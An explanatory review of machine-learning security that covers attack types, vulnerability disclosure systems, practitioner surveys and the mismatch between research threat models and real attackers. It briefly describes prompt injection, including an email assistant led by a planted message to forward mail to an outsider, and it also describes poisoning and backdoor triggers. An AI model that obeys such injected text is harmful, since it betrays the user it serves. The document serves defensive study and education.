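# How machine-learning security research reaches practitioners, and what existing efforts leave uncovered

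## How security findings reach the people who run systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can exploit this by corrupting the examples or by giving the finished model inputs that it handles wrongly. Researchers had shown by 2004 that machine-learning spam filters could be fooled, and the literature has grown considerably since. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report more than 11,000 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

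Most people who can use these findings are not researchers. They build, deploy, operate or defend machine-learning systems at work, and "practitioner" here means any of them. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who know about flaws in learning algorithms and the people who run systems that use them. Ordinary software has had such a line for decades. It is far from perfect, but several attempts to bring machine-learning security to practitioners copy parts of it.

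### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input, not the model itself. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label t chosen by the attacker, the classic version searches for the smallest change δ, measured by its Euclidean length, for which f(x + δ) = t. An attacker who has the model's parameters can follow its gradients to find δ. This is harder for an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Cruder versions require no mathematics. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

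Poisoning happens during training. The attacker plants or alters training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and get other malicious mail past it. They could try this because Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image.

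In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to build a copy. Companies that sell online access to a model usually want to keep its parameters secret, which is hard if the model is simple. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, computes a probability p from an input x according to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, where w and b are the parameters. Each query that returns p gives the attacker one linear equation in w and b, so if the model has n inputs, n + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the parameters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first attacks of this type against several online services, on neural networks and decision trees as well as logistic regressions. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since the attacker can use the copy to prepare an evasion attack on the original.

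Other attacks try to extract information about the training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was among the training examples. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their own training set, so a simple version of the attack classifies a record as a member if the model's error on it is below the training average. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Given the right opening words, language models also sometimes reproduce email addresses or phone numbers from their training text.

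In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This is possible because the model receives instructions and the material to work on through the same channel. The attacker can be the user (direct injection) or a third party who plants the text somewhere the model will read it (indirect injection). For example, an email assistant might read an incoming message that contains an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the victim is its user, who did nothing wrong.

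Defenses against these attacks are mostly partial. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training set, takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an attacker can learn about any single record, protects against membership inference but doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues found no mitigation that stops every known prompt injection technique.

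### The people who have to act

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study. In some organisations one person did both jobs, but the jobs are still worth distinguishing because they come with different powers.

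Model developers choose the data, train the model and can retrain it. A finding about poisoning helps them if it identifies something they can change, such as how they filter incoming training data. Security analysts rarely touch the model. They monitor activity across the organisation's machines, often through a security information and event management system (software that gathers logs in one place), and have to decide which newly published attacks are relevant to their employer.

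Incident responders take over once an attack is under way. In a ransomware attack, they would look for other machines connected to the infected one, take them off the network and examine them for the root cause. With a compromised model, this routine fails at an early step. Siva Kumar and colleagues left open which artefacts a responder should collect: the model file, the training data, the query log, or all of these and the surrounding software.

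Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, sending data to a cloud provider's model and getting predictions back. Such buyers cannot retrain the model and normally cannot inspect its training data. They can only restrict what the system can reach, press the supplier to fix it, or stop using it.

### From a report to a patch

If someone finds a flaw in a widely used web server and publishes it immediately, attackers learn of it before the server's owners have a fix to install. The usual alternative is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and the public hears later. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) reduces the process to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until nothing remains to be done. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University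 that has coordinated such reports since 1988. It can act as an intermediary between finders and vendors, the companies or projects that make the products. Its staff often encounter vendors that have no process for receiving outside reports.

The flaw also needs a name so that everyone knows they are discussing the same thing, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme supplies one. MITRE, a US non-profit, leads the programme and delegates assigning identifiers to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each with its own scope. According to Spring and colleagues, there were about 120 CNAs in 2020, and the list had grown from 1,500 vulnerabilities in its first year, 1999, to about 140,000.

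A CVE identifier refers to a flaw in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, lists the types of mistake that produce such flaws. "Buffer overflow", where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, is a CWE entry, and many CVE entries may be examples of it. The CWE entry mainly helps programmers who want to avoid repeating the mistake. An operator deals with something more specific than either, an instance, which is one machine in one organisation with the flawed product installed.

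NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and says a new CVE record typically appears there within an hour of publication. The record then waits for enrichment, in which NIST staff read its references and add a weakness type, a machine-readable list of affected products, and a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For example, CVE-2020-0674, a 2020 flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run their own code remotely, had a base score of 7.5 out of 10. The score describes technical severity, which is only part of the risk to an organisation.

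Enrichment has become less dependable. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritised three groups of records (SiliconANGLE, 2026): flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software deemed critical under a federal executive order. Other records still enter the database but have no scheduled date for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Operators of machine-learning products outside the three groups will therefore depend much more on what the numbering authority wrote.

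The next step, matching known vulnerabilities to installed software, makes the system work at scale. An organisation keeps an inventory of its software or runs a scanner that identifies it. If the scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, a lookup shows that this version is vulnerable to CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update. No one at the organisation has to read a research paper or understand the flaw. However, tools that work from CVE identifiers overlook any vulnerability without one. Spring and colleagues note that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier.

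The last step is installing the patch. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system. A mitigation leaves the code in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering the traffic that reaches it. A provider of online software can often repair its service for most customers quickly, but software on a customer's own machine stays vulnerable until the customer acts. Some devices need new firmware or a physical replacement, which CERT/CC does not expect to happen quickly, if at all.

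### What ATT&CK adds

Patching fixes one flaw at a time, but attackers also use techniques that no software update can end, such as sending a deceptive email to gain initial access. MITRE ATT&CK is a public, searchable catalogue of these techniques, drawn from researchers' work and from attacks by states. An entry describes a technique and lists the hacking groups known to use it, ways to detect it and further reading.

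A defender can work through the ATT&CK catalogue, checking whether each technique would leave a trace in the organisation's logs and whether anyone would notice it. The defender can then start recording any missing events and write detection rules for traces that would go unnoticed. Siva Kumar and colleagues point to Sigma, a common format for such rules, which lets many other organisations use one analyst's work. ATT&CK is therefore useful even when vendors have nothing to patch, which made it an attractive model for machine learning. MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems.

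### Four questions

The Apache case goes well because several separate steps succeed, and an effort to inform practitioners about machine-learning attacks can fail at any of them. Four questions distinguish these steps.

1. Does the effort cover the finding? Even the CVE programme has limits here. It generally leaves out the mistakes that a single administrator makes in setting up a server, although these can be just as dangerous.
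2. Does the right person receive it? A published paper is open to everyone and may still never reach the analyst who needs it. A scanner's alert goes to whoever looks after the server.
3. Can that person tell whether their own system is affected? Siva Kumar and colleagues put the analyst's reaction to news of an attack in one line: "Is my organization affected by the attack?" For Apache, a version number answers it. In 2020 the organisations in their study had no means of scanning a machine-learning environment for known weaknesses of this kind.
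4. Is there something they can do? A complete fix is not necessary for a yes. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and limit the model's permissions accordingly, which a practitioner can do today. Other remedies are open only to some. When users poisoned Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, in 2016, the company took it offline within about a day, but the maker of a model inside a device that customers already own may not have that choice.

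### Main efforts since 2020

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of the existing resources. The table also includes the earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). "By" before a date means that the effort existed then and may be older.

| Date | Effort | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
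| By 2020 | CleverHans, SecML, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Software libraries for testing models against attacks | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
| 2020 | Microsoft interview study | Interviews at 28 organisations, with a list of missing tools and practices | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
| October 2020 | CVE thought experiment | Analysis of what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers | Spring and colleagues |
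| By 2022 | AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Open database of AI vulnerabilities and reports | Krawczyk and colleagues |
| 2024 | NIST taxonomy, earlier edition | Common terms for attacks and mitigations | Vassilev and colleagues |
| March 2025 | NIST taxonomy, 2025 edition | Attacks and mitigations for predictive and generative AI, with an index of attack types | Vassilev and colleagues |
| By March 2025 | MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques and cases for AI systems | Vassilev and colleagues |
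| By March 2025 | Garak, PyRIT | Open-source tools for finding weaknesses in models | Vassilev and colleagues |
| By March 2026 | AI Incident Database | Public archive of reports of harm involving AI systems | Krawczyk and colleagues |
| By March 2026 | Guidance from OWASP, ENISA and Google | Documents on attack types, controls and secure development | Krawczyk and colleagues |

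## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Practitioners may ignore a published attack because they have never heard of it, think another team deals with it, have no tool that would help, or understand it but have more urgent problems. A better catalogue of attacks would help those who have never heard of them, but not those who know about them and have decided that stolen passwords matter more. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out which of these reasons apply, mostly by asking practitioners.

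### The 2020 interviews

Later researchers usually start from the figures Siva Kumar and colleagues collected in interviews with 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity companies, and most of the others worked in healthcare, government or banking. The interviewers chose only organisations with fairly mature machine learning, so this group should have been better prepared than most. Even so, only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

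The paper gives two versions of its best-known figure. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, but the findings report 22 of 25, excluding three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction seems to count those three as lacking tools. The percentages are almost the same (89% and 88%), but the results support only 22 of 25.

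Each organisation also picked the one attack that would hurt it most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, while model extraction got six and evasion only two. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first partly because of the fame of Tay, the chatbot that users poisoned in 2016. A financial technology company that used models to recommend products to its customers cited the attack on Tay as the kind it worried about.

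The interviewers then compared what they had heard with Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a routine of security checks at each stage of building software. Microsoft developed it after a worm called Code Red hit its web servers in 2001. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed what machine learning lacked at each stage, so the list is partly their own diagnosis and not a tally of interviewees' wishes. They asked researchers for:

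- During development: a curated, searchable repository of attacks; secure coding rules; tools that look for weaknesses in code and models; logs of security-relevant events; and detection rules that analysts can share.
- Before deployment: attack tests that run automatically whenever the software is built; red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf; and "transparency centres" where outsiders can inspect code and models.
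- During an attack: identifiers and severity scores for vulnerabilities; playbooks for responders; forensic methods; and ways to patch a model.

They wanted researchers to register each new attack in the MITRE ATT&CK repository, so that analysts could look up attacks on models and on ordinary software in the same place. MITRE ATLAS later took up much of this idea. Their request for logs, also borrowed from ordinary security, was that developers run the most harmful attacks against their own systems and make sure security analysts could see the traces.

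### Not knowing

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees to learn how developers picture attacks on machine learning. Two large multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Each participant described a project of their own, drew its steps on a shared online whiteboard and talked about where someone might attack it. The interviewers brought up specific attacks only after that.

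Of the 14 participants who filled in a background questionnaire, nine had PhDs and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Yet participants knew few of the attacks well, and more than a third of all participants felt insecure about the subject. They also mixed attacks on models with ordinary security, and might start a sentence about evasion and finish it with cryptographic keys.

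This is partly confused and partly reasonable. Participants tended to describe whole workflows, sometimes with several models, while researchers usually study one model on its own. Someone responsible for the whole workflow does have to worry about the keys. But they may mistake a defence against one problem for a defence against the other. For example, encrypting a model's training data does not stop a stranger from sending the model a manipulated image.

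Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked why machine-learning practitioners don't learn about attacks on their systems. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and interviewed each for 90 minutes. The job advert didn't mention security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning. Some of the others confused it with generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic data by training two models against each other. Only one of the 21 had implemented a defence.

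Participants said that the field moves too fast to follow, so they learned what a project, an employer or a degree course required. Those requirements almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Only one person recalled being assigned a task that explicitly involved adversarial machine learning, and that person worked for a defence contractor. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to explain to data suppliers that such attacks really happen.

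Academic papers were one of the main sources for anyone who did want to learn, but several participants found them difficult. The defence contractor, who often read papers, guessed that about one in ten of the practitioners they knew could do the same. Another participant didn't have time to read enough to keep up. A third could follow the techniques but rarely found anything about whether they would work in practice. Publishing more papers, even free ones, won't help these people much.

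Several participants had come across the subject only by chance, in podcasts or on sites such as Reddit and Medium. These sources reached people that papers didn't, but one participant complained that they focused on the hacking and covered little of the modelling. Three participants had encountered the subject at university. Each could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a concrete defence.

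The most recent of these studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in how people keep up with threats to machine learning. It surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, privacy or machine learning. Seven said they kept up, mostly through social media such as X and LinkedIn. One named the proceedings of a research conference. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, a popular way to learn ordinary security in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden "flag".

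Kakkad and colleagues therefore built two such exercises and tried them on 15 students. In the easier one, players fed example sentences to a self-training classifier until it recognised six types of product with at least 80% confidence. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake a particular cookie for something else. Twelve students solved the first within the 15 minutes allowed for each, but none solved the second, the only one that involved an attack. Afterwards the students were somewhat more positive about learning machine learning this way, but the researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid them $50. They measured the students' opinions but did not test whether they could defend a model.

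*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on whether practitioners would act if they knew more. In its anonymous questionnaire of 139 unpaid respondents, the 40 who called themselves knowledgeable about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the individual attacks. They also reported more mitigations in their organisations (p = 0.0024), including measures such as documentation and incident response plans. Grosse and colleagues compare the relationship to the chicken and the egg, since knowledge could lead to action, but people who already worry about attacks could equally be the ones who read about them.

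### Whose job it is

People who know about the attacks may still see them as another team's problem. One engineer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields. Companies rarely made clear who had to defend a model. Machine-learning teams and security teams worked apart, and so did the teams that handled different parts of the same system. This separation matters a lot for poisoning, because the attack enters through the data and the damage shows up in the model.

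Clients have some influence over whether practitioners get security training. One participant took security courses only because big clients wanted to see the certificates. But Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on models, so clients who cared about such attacks had no standard certificate to ask for. Several participants doubted that their clients or managers had heard of these attacks.

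In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that organisations passed responsibility for securing machine learning to their suppliers. Many security analysts expected popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against attacks on machine learning already, probably because big companies had released them. A toolkit can be free of bugs and still produce a model that someone can fool or poison, so this assumption fails here, though it is often fair for ordinary software. Organisations that bought machine learning as a service likewise expected their provider to supply robust algorithms. That is more understandable because the buyer can't retrain the model, but the buyer can at least ask what the provider has tested.

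### Missing tools

A practitioner who accepts the job still has to find out whether their own model is vulnerable. The participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew how to test and monitor ordinary software, but almost none had tested, or even considered testing, a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

Free libraries for testing models existed by 2020, but Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted them to cover more attacks, including model extraction and membership inference. They also wanted the tests to run automatically as part of the normal software release process, because an engineer who has to learn a separate tool may never use it. Several of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed complained that defences from research papers rarely came as packages they could use in a real product.

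A usable defence also can't reduce a model's accuracy or speed too much. About two-thirds of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners. Of these, 35.8% needed results in real time, and only 11% said that their application was not time-critical at all. A defence that runs every input through the model many times would be too slow for a large share of these systems.

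### Bigger worries

Some practitioners deliberately give attacks on models low priority. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that their main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked their 139 respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI, before mentioning any particular attack. The largest group of answers, with 52 mentions, concerned data, including leaks and the difficulty of sharing sensitive records. Ordinary security problems, such as access control, came up 35 times, and attacks on machine learning came up 21 times. About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it was likely.

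They also asked whether anyone had ever got around the respondent's AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, which sounds like a lot. But when the researchers asked what had happened, only five described anything that was clearly an attack on machine learning:

- Users spammed a recruitment system to optimise their job search.
- Workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.
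- A system was "retrained to provide false outputs", with no further details.
- Two respondents described image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Of the other 19, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. If the two vehicle cases were accidents, three of the 139 respondents (about 2%) had seen a deliberate attack of this type. Putting phishing first looks sensible on that evidence. But people can only report attacks they noticed, and none of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed were monitoring their models.

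Respondents also explained why they did or didn't find particular attacks relevant, often for reasons specific to their systems. In fourteen answers, respondents dismissed poisoning because outsiders had no access to the training data. Some people weren't worried about model extraction because they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Others had spent heavily on training and feared that a competitor would get the result for very little. Membership inference worried people who held private records, but not those who had trained on public data. These positions are all reasonable if the facts behind them are right.

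The later survey, by Grosse and colleagues (2023), can be used to check some of those facts. Each attack requires a certain kind of access, so the researchers asked practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems and compared the answers with the access assumed in academic papers. The table shows the share of respondents whose systems gave outsiders the necessary access.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of respondents |
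|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | Training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion using the model's parameters | Parameters, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the parameters | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
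| Attribute inference (learning a general property of the training data) | Parameters | 4.8% |

Each of these attacks is possible against some real systems, but few systems are open to the ones that need inside access. A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to anything. These numbers measure only the opportunity to attack, since an outsider who can submit inputs may have no reason to attack and may not succeed.

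Grosse and colleagues (2023) conclude that researchers are often too generous in what they assume an attacker can do. They examined 11 papers on evasion attacks without access to the model's parameters, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents had a query limit in that range. Most of the rest allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Counting every system that permits at least 100 queries brings the share to nearly 29%. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing model extraction.

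The answers about poisoning are less reassuring than the 6.6% suggests. Most respondents (71.6%) said that outsiders could not access their training data. But only 47.1% of that group used no public data, and a tenth got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker who can change a public source can poison the data without breaking into the company. Nearly half of all respondents also took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data, so they could inherit a backdoor. Practitioners who rule out poisoning because outsiders can't access their data should therefore check where the data and the model came from.

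### How far the answers can be trusted

Most of these studies are small, and they found their participants in very different ways.

| Study | Published | Participants | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 2020 | 28 organisations | Organisations with mature machine learning; no start-ups |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 2021 | 15 people | Personal contacts, start-up databases, LinkedIn and email |
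| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | 2022 | 139 people | Personal contacts, social media and online communities |
| Mink and colleagues | 2023 | 21 people | Upwork, with no mention of security |
| Grosse and colleagues (2023) | 2023 | 271 people | Personal contacts, social media, Slack groups and LinkedIn |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 2026 | 12 professionals and 15 students | A conference, an alumni network and a university campus |

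Small samples leave a lot of room for error. The 2020 study found working knowledge at five of 28 organisations. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 36%. Larger samples narrow the range. For a proportion p from n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest at p = 0.5. With n = 271, that maximum is about 6 percentage points, the figure Grosse and colleagues (2023) report for their survey.

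But that formula also assumes random sampling, which none of these researchers used. People who answer an unpaid questionnaire about AI security are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Grosse and colleagues (2022) recruited partly from a community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the free testing libraries. Nine people they contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or did not see the relevance. The survey's estimate that 28.7% know about adversarial machine learning is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The survey also included 35 academics without industry experience. The Upwork interviews avoid the bias toward people interested in security, but freelancers may see less of a company's security team than permanent staff do.

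Self-reporting also introduces errors. Grosse and colleagues (2022) included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it well below the real ones, which is a good sign, but some still said they were very concerned about it. Five answers about evasion referred to training data, which suggests that those respondents had a different attack in mind. In the 2023 survey, the researchers asked how detectable attacks were on a scale from 1 to 100, but they dropped the question because the answers clustered so evenly around 50.

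The 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues needs the most caution. They report that people with experience or education in security were more concerned about attacks on models. But the main question they used to measure concern, as printed in the appendix, was whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. They also ran six statistical tests on 12 people. A standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the result for education in privacy (p = 0.001) would remain significant. They say themselves that the sample is too small to generalise from.

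Interviews are much better at showing that a barrier exists, and how it works, than at showing how common it is. Bieringer and colleagues heard no new topics after eight interviews, which is decent evidence that they had found the main themes among European start-ups but doesn't show how many start-ups each theme applies to. The interviews by Mink and colleagues make it very believable that some practitioners can't use research papers, but they don't establish whether the share is 30% or 80%.

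For the same reason, it's hard to say whether things have improved since 2020. The early study counted organisations with working knowledge, Grosse and colleagues (2022) counted individuals who called themselves knowledgeable, and Mink and colleagues counted people who knew of the subject at all, so the figures don't show a trend. Three of 25 organisations reported defences in 2020, and one of 21 individuals did in 2023. Poisoning was still the most feared attack in the 2022 survey, though the results did not confirm that practitioners saw the whole subject as futuristic. The 2020 numbers are now dated, but the later studies neither overturn them nor repeat the measurement.

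Even the newest paper relies partly on older data, since Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of their professionals at a conference in March 2023. Most of these studies are about people who build or train models. Mink and colleagues required experience with predictive models, and Grosse and colleagues (2023) excluded anyone who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Their results therefore provide little evidence about prompt injection, or about developers who connect a purchased language model to a company's email without training one themselves.

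## What research papers assume and what attackers do

Many practitioners worry less about attacks on models than about phishing and malware, and they could be right. If attackers don't use the methods in research papers, telling practitioners about those methods won't protect them much. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers mostly get past machine learning with simple tricks, while researchers study mathematically elaborate attacks. Four of the six authors worked for companies (Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence), so they could describe systems that academics rarely see from the inside.

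### What "computing gradients" means

An image classifier turns the numbers that make up a picture into a score for each possible label. Its gradient is a list with one entry for each of those input numbers. Each entry shows how quickly the model's error grows if that number goes up slightly. With this list, an attacker knows which way to nudge every pixel. A standard method called projected gradient descent repeats this step:

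x′ = Clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the current image, y its correct label, L the model's error, ∇L the gradient and α the size of the nudge. "Clip" keeps every pixel within a small distance of its original value. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to an ordinary image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 93% to about 2%, although no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

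An attacker without the model's parameters can only estimate its gradients, either from queries or from a copy of the model. Some models, such as decision trees, don't have gradients to follow.

### How attackers get past real systems

Facebook treats the model that judges a post's content as its last line of defence against spam. Before that, one layer looks for scripts and bots, another for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for suspicious behaviour such as posting very quickly. Papers on evading spam filters usually attack a single content model and let the attacker query it freely and see each decision. On Facebook, that many queries would look like automation. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post might lead to a ban one time and a CAPTCHA the next.

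Spammers also have to make money, and because very few people who see a spam post buy anything, they need to post a lot. This makes them behave differently from normal users. A patient spammer could imitate a normal user and get past the behaviour checks, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to bother for so little return. The case explains why a research attack might fail on Facebook, but their paper gives no figures for how much spam each layer catches, so we can't tell how often such an attack would fail.

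The second case, which comes closer to a measurement, draws on the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to spot web pages imitating well-known companies. Pages that the detector can't classify confidently go to human analysts. In July 2022, the analysts received 9,174 such pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

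The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16. Many pages combined several of these tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. The researchers saw little resemblance to gradient-based attacks, but they add that nobody can currently tell for certain whether an attacker computed a change or guessed it.

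This sample includes only pages that made the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that worked so well that the detector confidently passed the page. The authors also picked out the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed attacks that make changes people can't see, as many research attacks do. These limits weaken the study as evidence that phishers use only simple tricks, though it is still good evidence that they use them.

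The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants saw only each detector's estimated probability that a page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used.

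| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often use the number of queries as the cost of an attack, which would make the winners' attack the cheapest. But the winners were two people who relied on an expert knowledge of HTML and finished on the last day, while one person working alone took third place in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated most of its work and so may have spent the least human effort. (Nobody recorded the hours, so the authors' estimate that the winners took eight times as long as the third-placed contestant is rough.)

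The competition is less helpful for predicting what criminals would do. The winners said they first considered copying the model, a well-known research technique, but decided against it because it takes many queries, which lost points in the competition. A criminal wouldn't have that scoring penalty and might well choose differently.

An appendix describes a 2020 malware competition in which the winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. That defence included a layer to catch attackers who probed it with repeated queries, but the winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector by hiding each one inside another program. Simple attacks can therefore beat defenders who have thought carefully about machine learning.

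### What the papers test

The authors then reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focus on attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Study evasion | 52% |
| Use only deep learning (neural networks) | 89% |
| Test on images | 63% |
| Test on malware, phishing or network intrusions | 5% |
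| Test a model without the system around it | Nearly 80% |
| Experiment on a real system | 20% |
| Never mention costs | 27% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of studies that test a model alone, 20% in its main text and nearly 80% in its appendix. The higher figure fits its argument that most studies overlook the system around the model. None of the real systems in these studies hid its workings from ordinary users, as Facebook's spam defences do.

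Fewer than 30% of the papers measured the cost of an attack in 2019, but more than 60% did in the next two years. They usually measured it in queries or lost accuracy and left out the attacker's time and skill. Two papers put the price of their queries to commercial services at only a few dollars, so an attack from a research paper isn't always expensive.

The review records how much knowledge each paper gives the attacker, but it gives no overall figure or trend because every paper combined different assumptions and the terms were inconsistent. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data in some papers but not in others, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker knows about as much as another's "white-box" attacker. In the survey of 271 practitioners, fewer than 5% said that outsiders could get their model's parameters.

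Eykholt and colleagues show how such an assumption can undermine an attack, using a 2023 paper on fooling a model that flags hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to hide the improper one. The paper assumes the attacker has full access to the detection model, which a hospital's IT staff would normally control. A weaker version assumes the attacker knows 30% of the week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from their own work and could hardly learn the rest by watching colleagues. Someone in IT might have the whole log, but could probably bypass the detector.

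Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Researchers should state what the attacker knows and can do for every part of the system. They should also drop terms like "white-box" and say exactly which parts the attacker can read or change.
- They should estimate costs for both sides, including human effort. An attack's likelihood depends on its cost and benefit to the attacker. Its risk depends on that likelihood and the damage, and defenders can then compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.
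- Companies and academics should work together. Companies needn't publish their systems, but they could offer rewards for finding flaws or describe roughly how their systems fit together.
- Researchers should publish their code, and their colleagues should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from. Only 51% of the 88 papers came with public code.

Comparing costs is hard because the people who choose a defence may not bear the losses when it fails. If ransomware gets past a malware detector, the customer may pay the ransom while a contract or insurance protects the company that built the detector. That company has less reason to spend money defending against rare types of attack.

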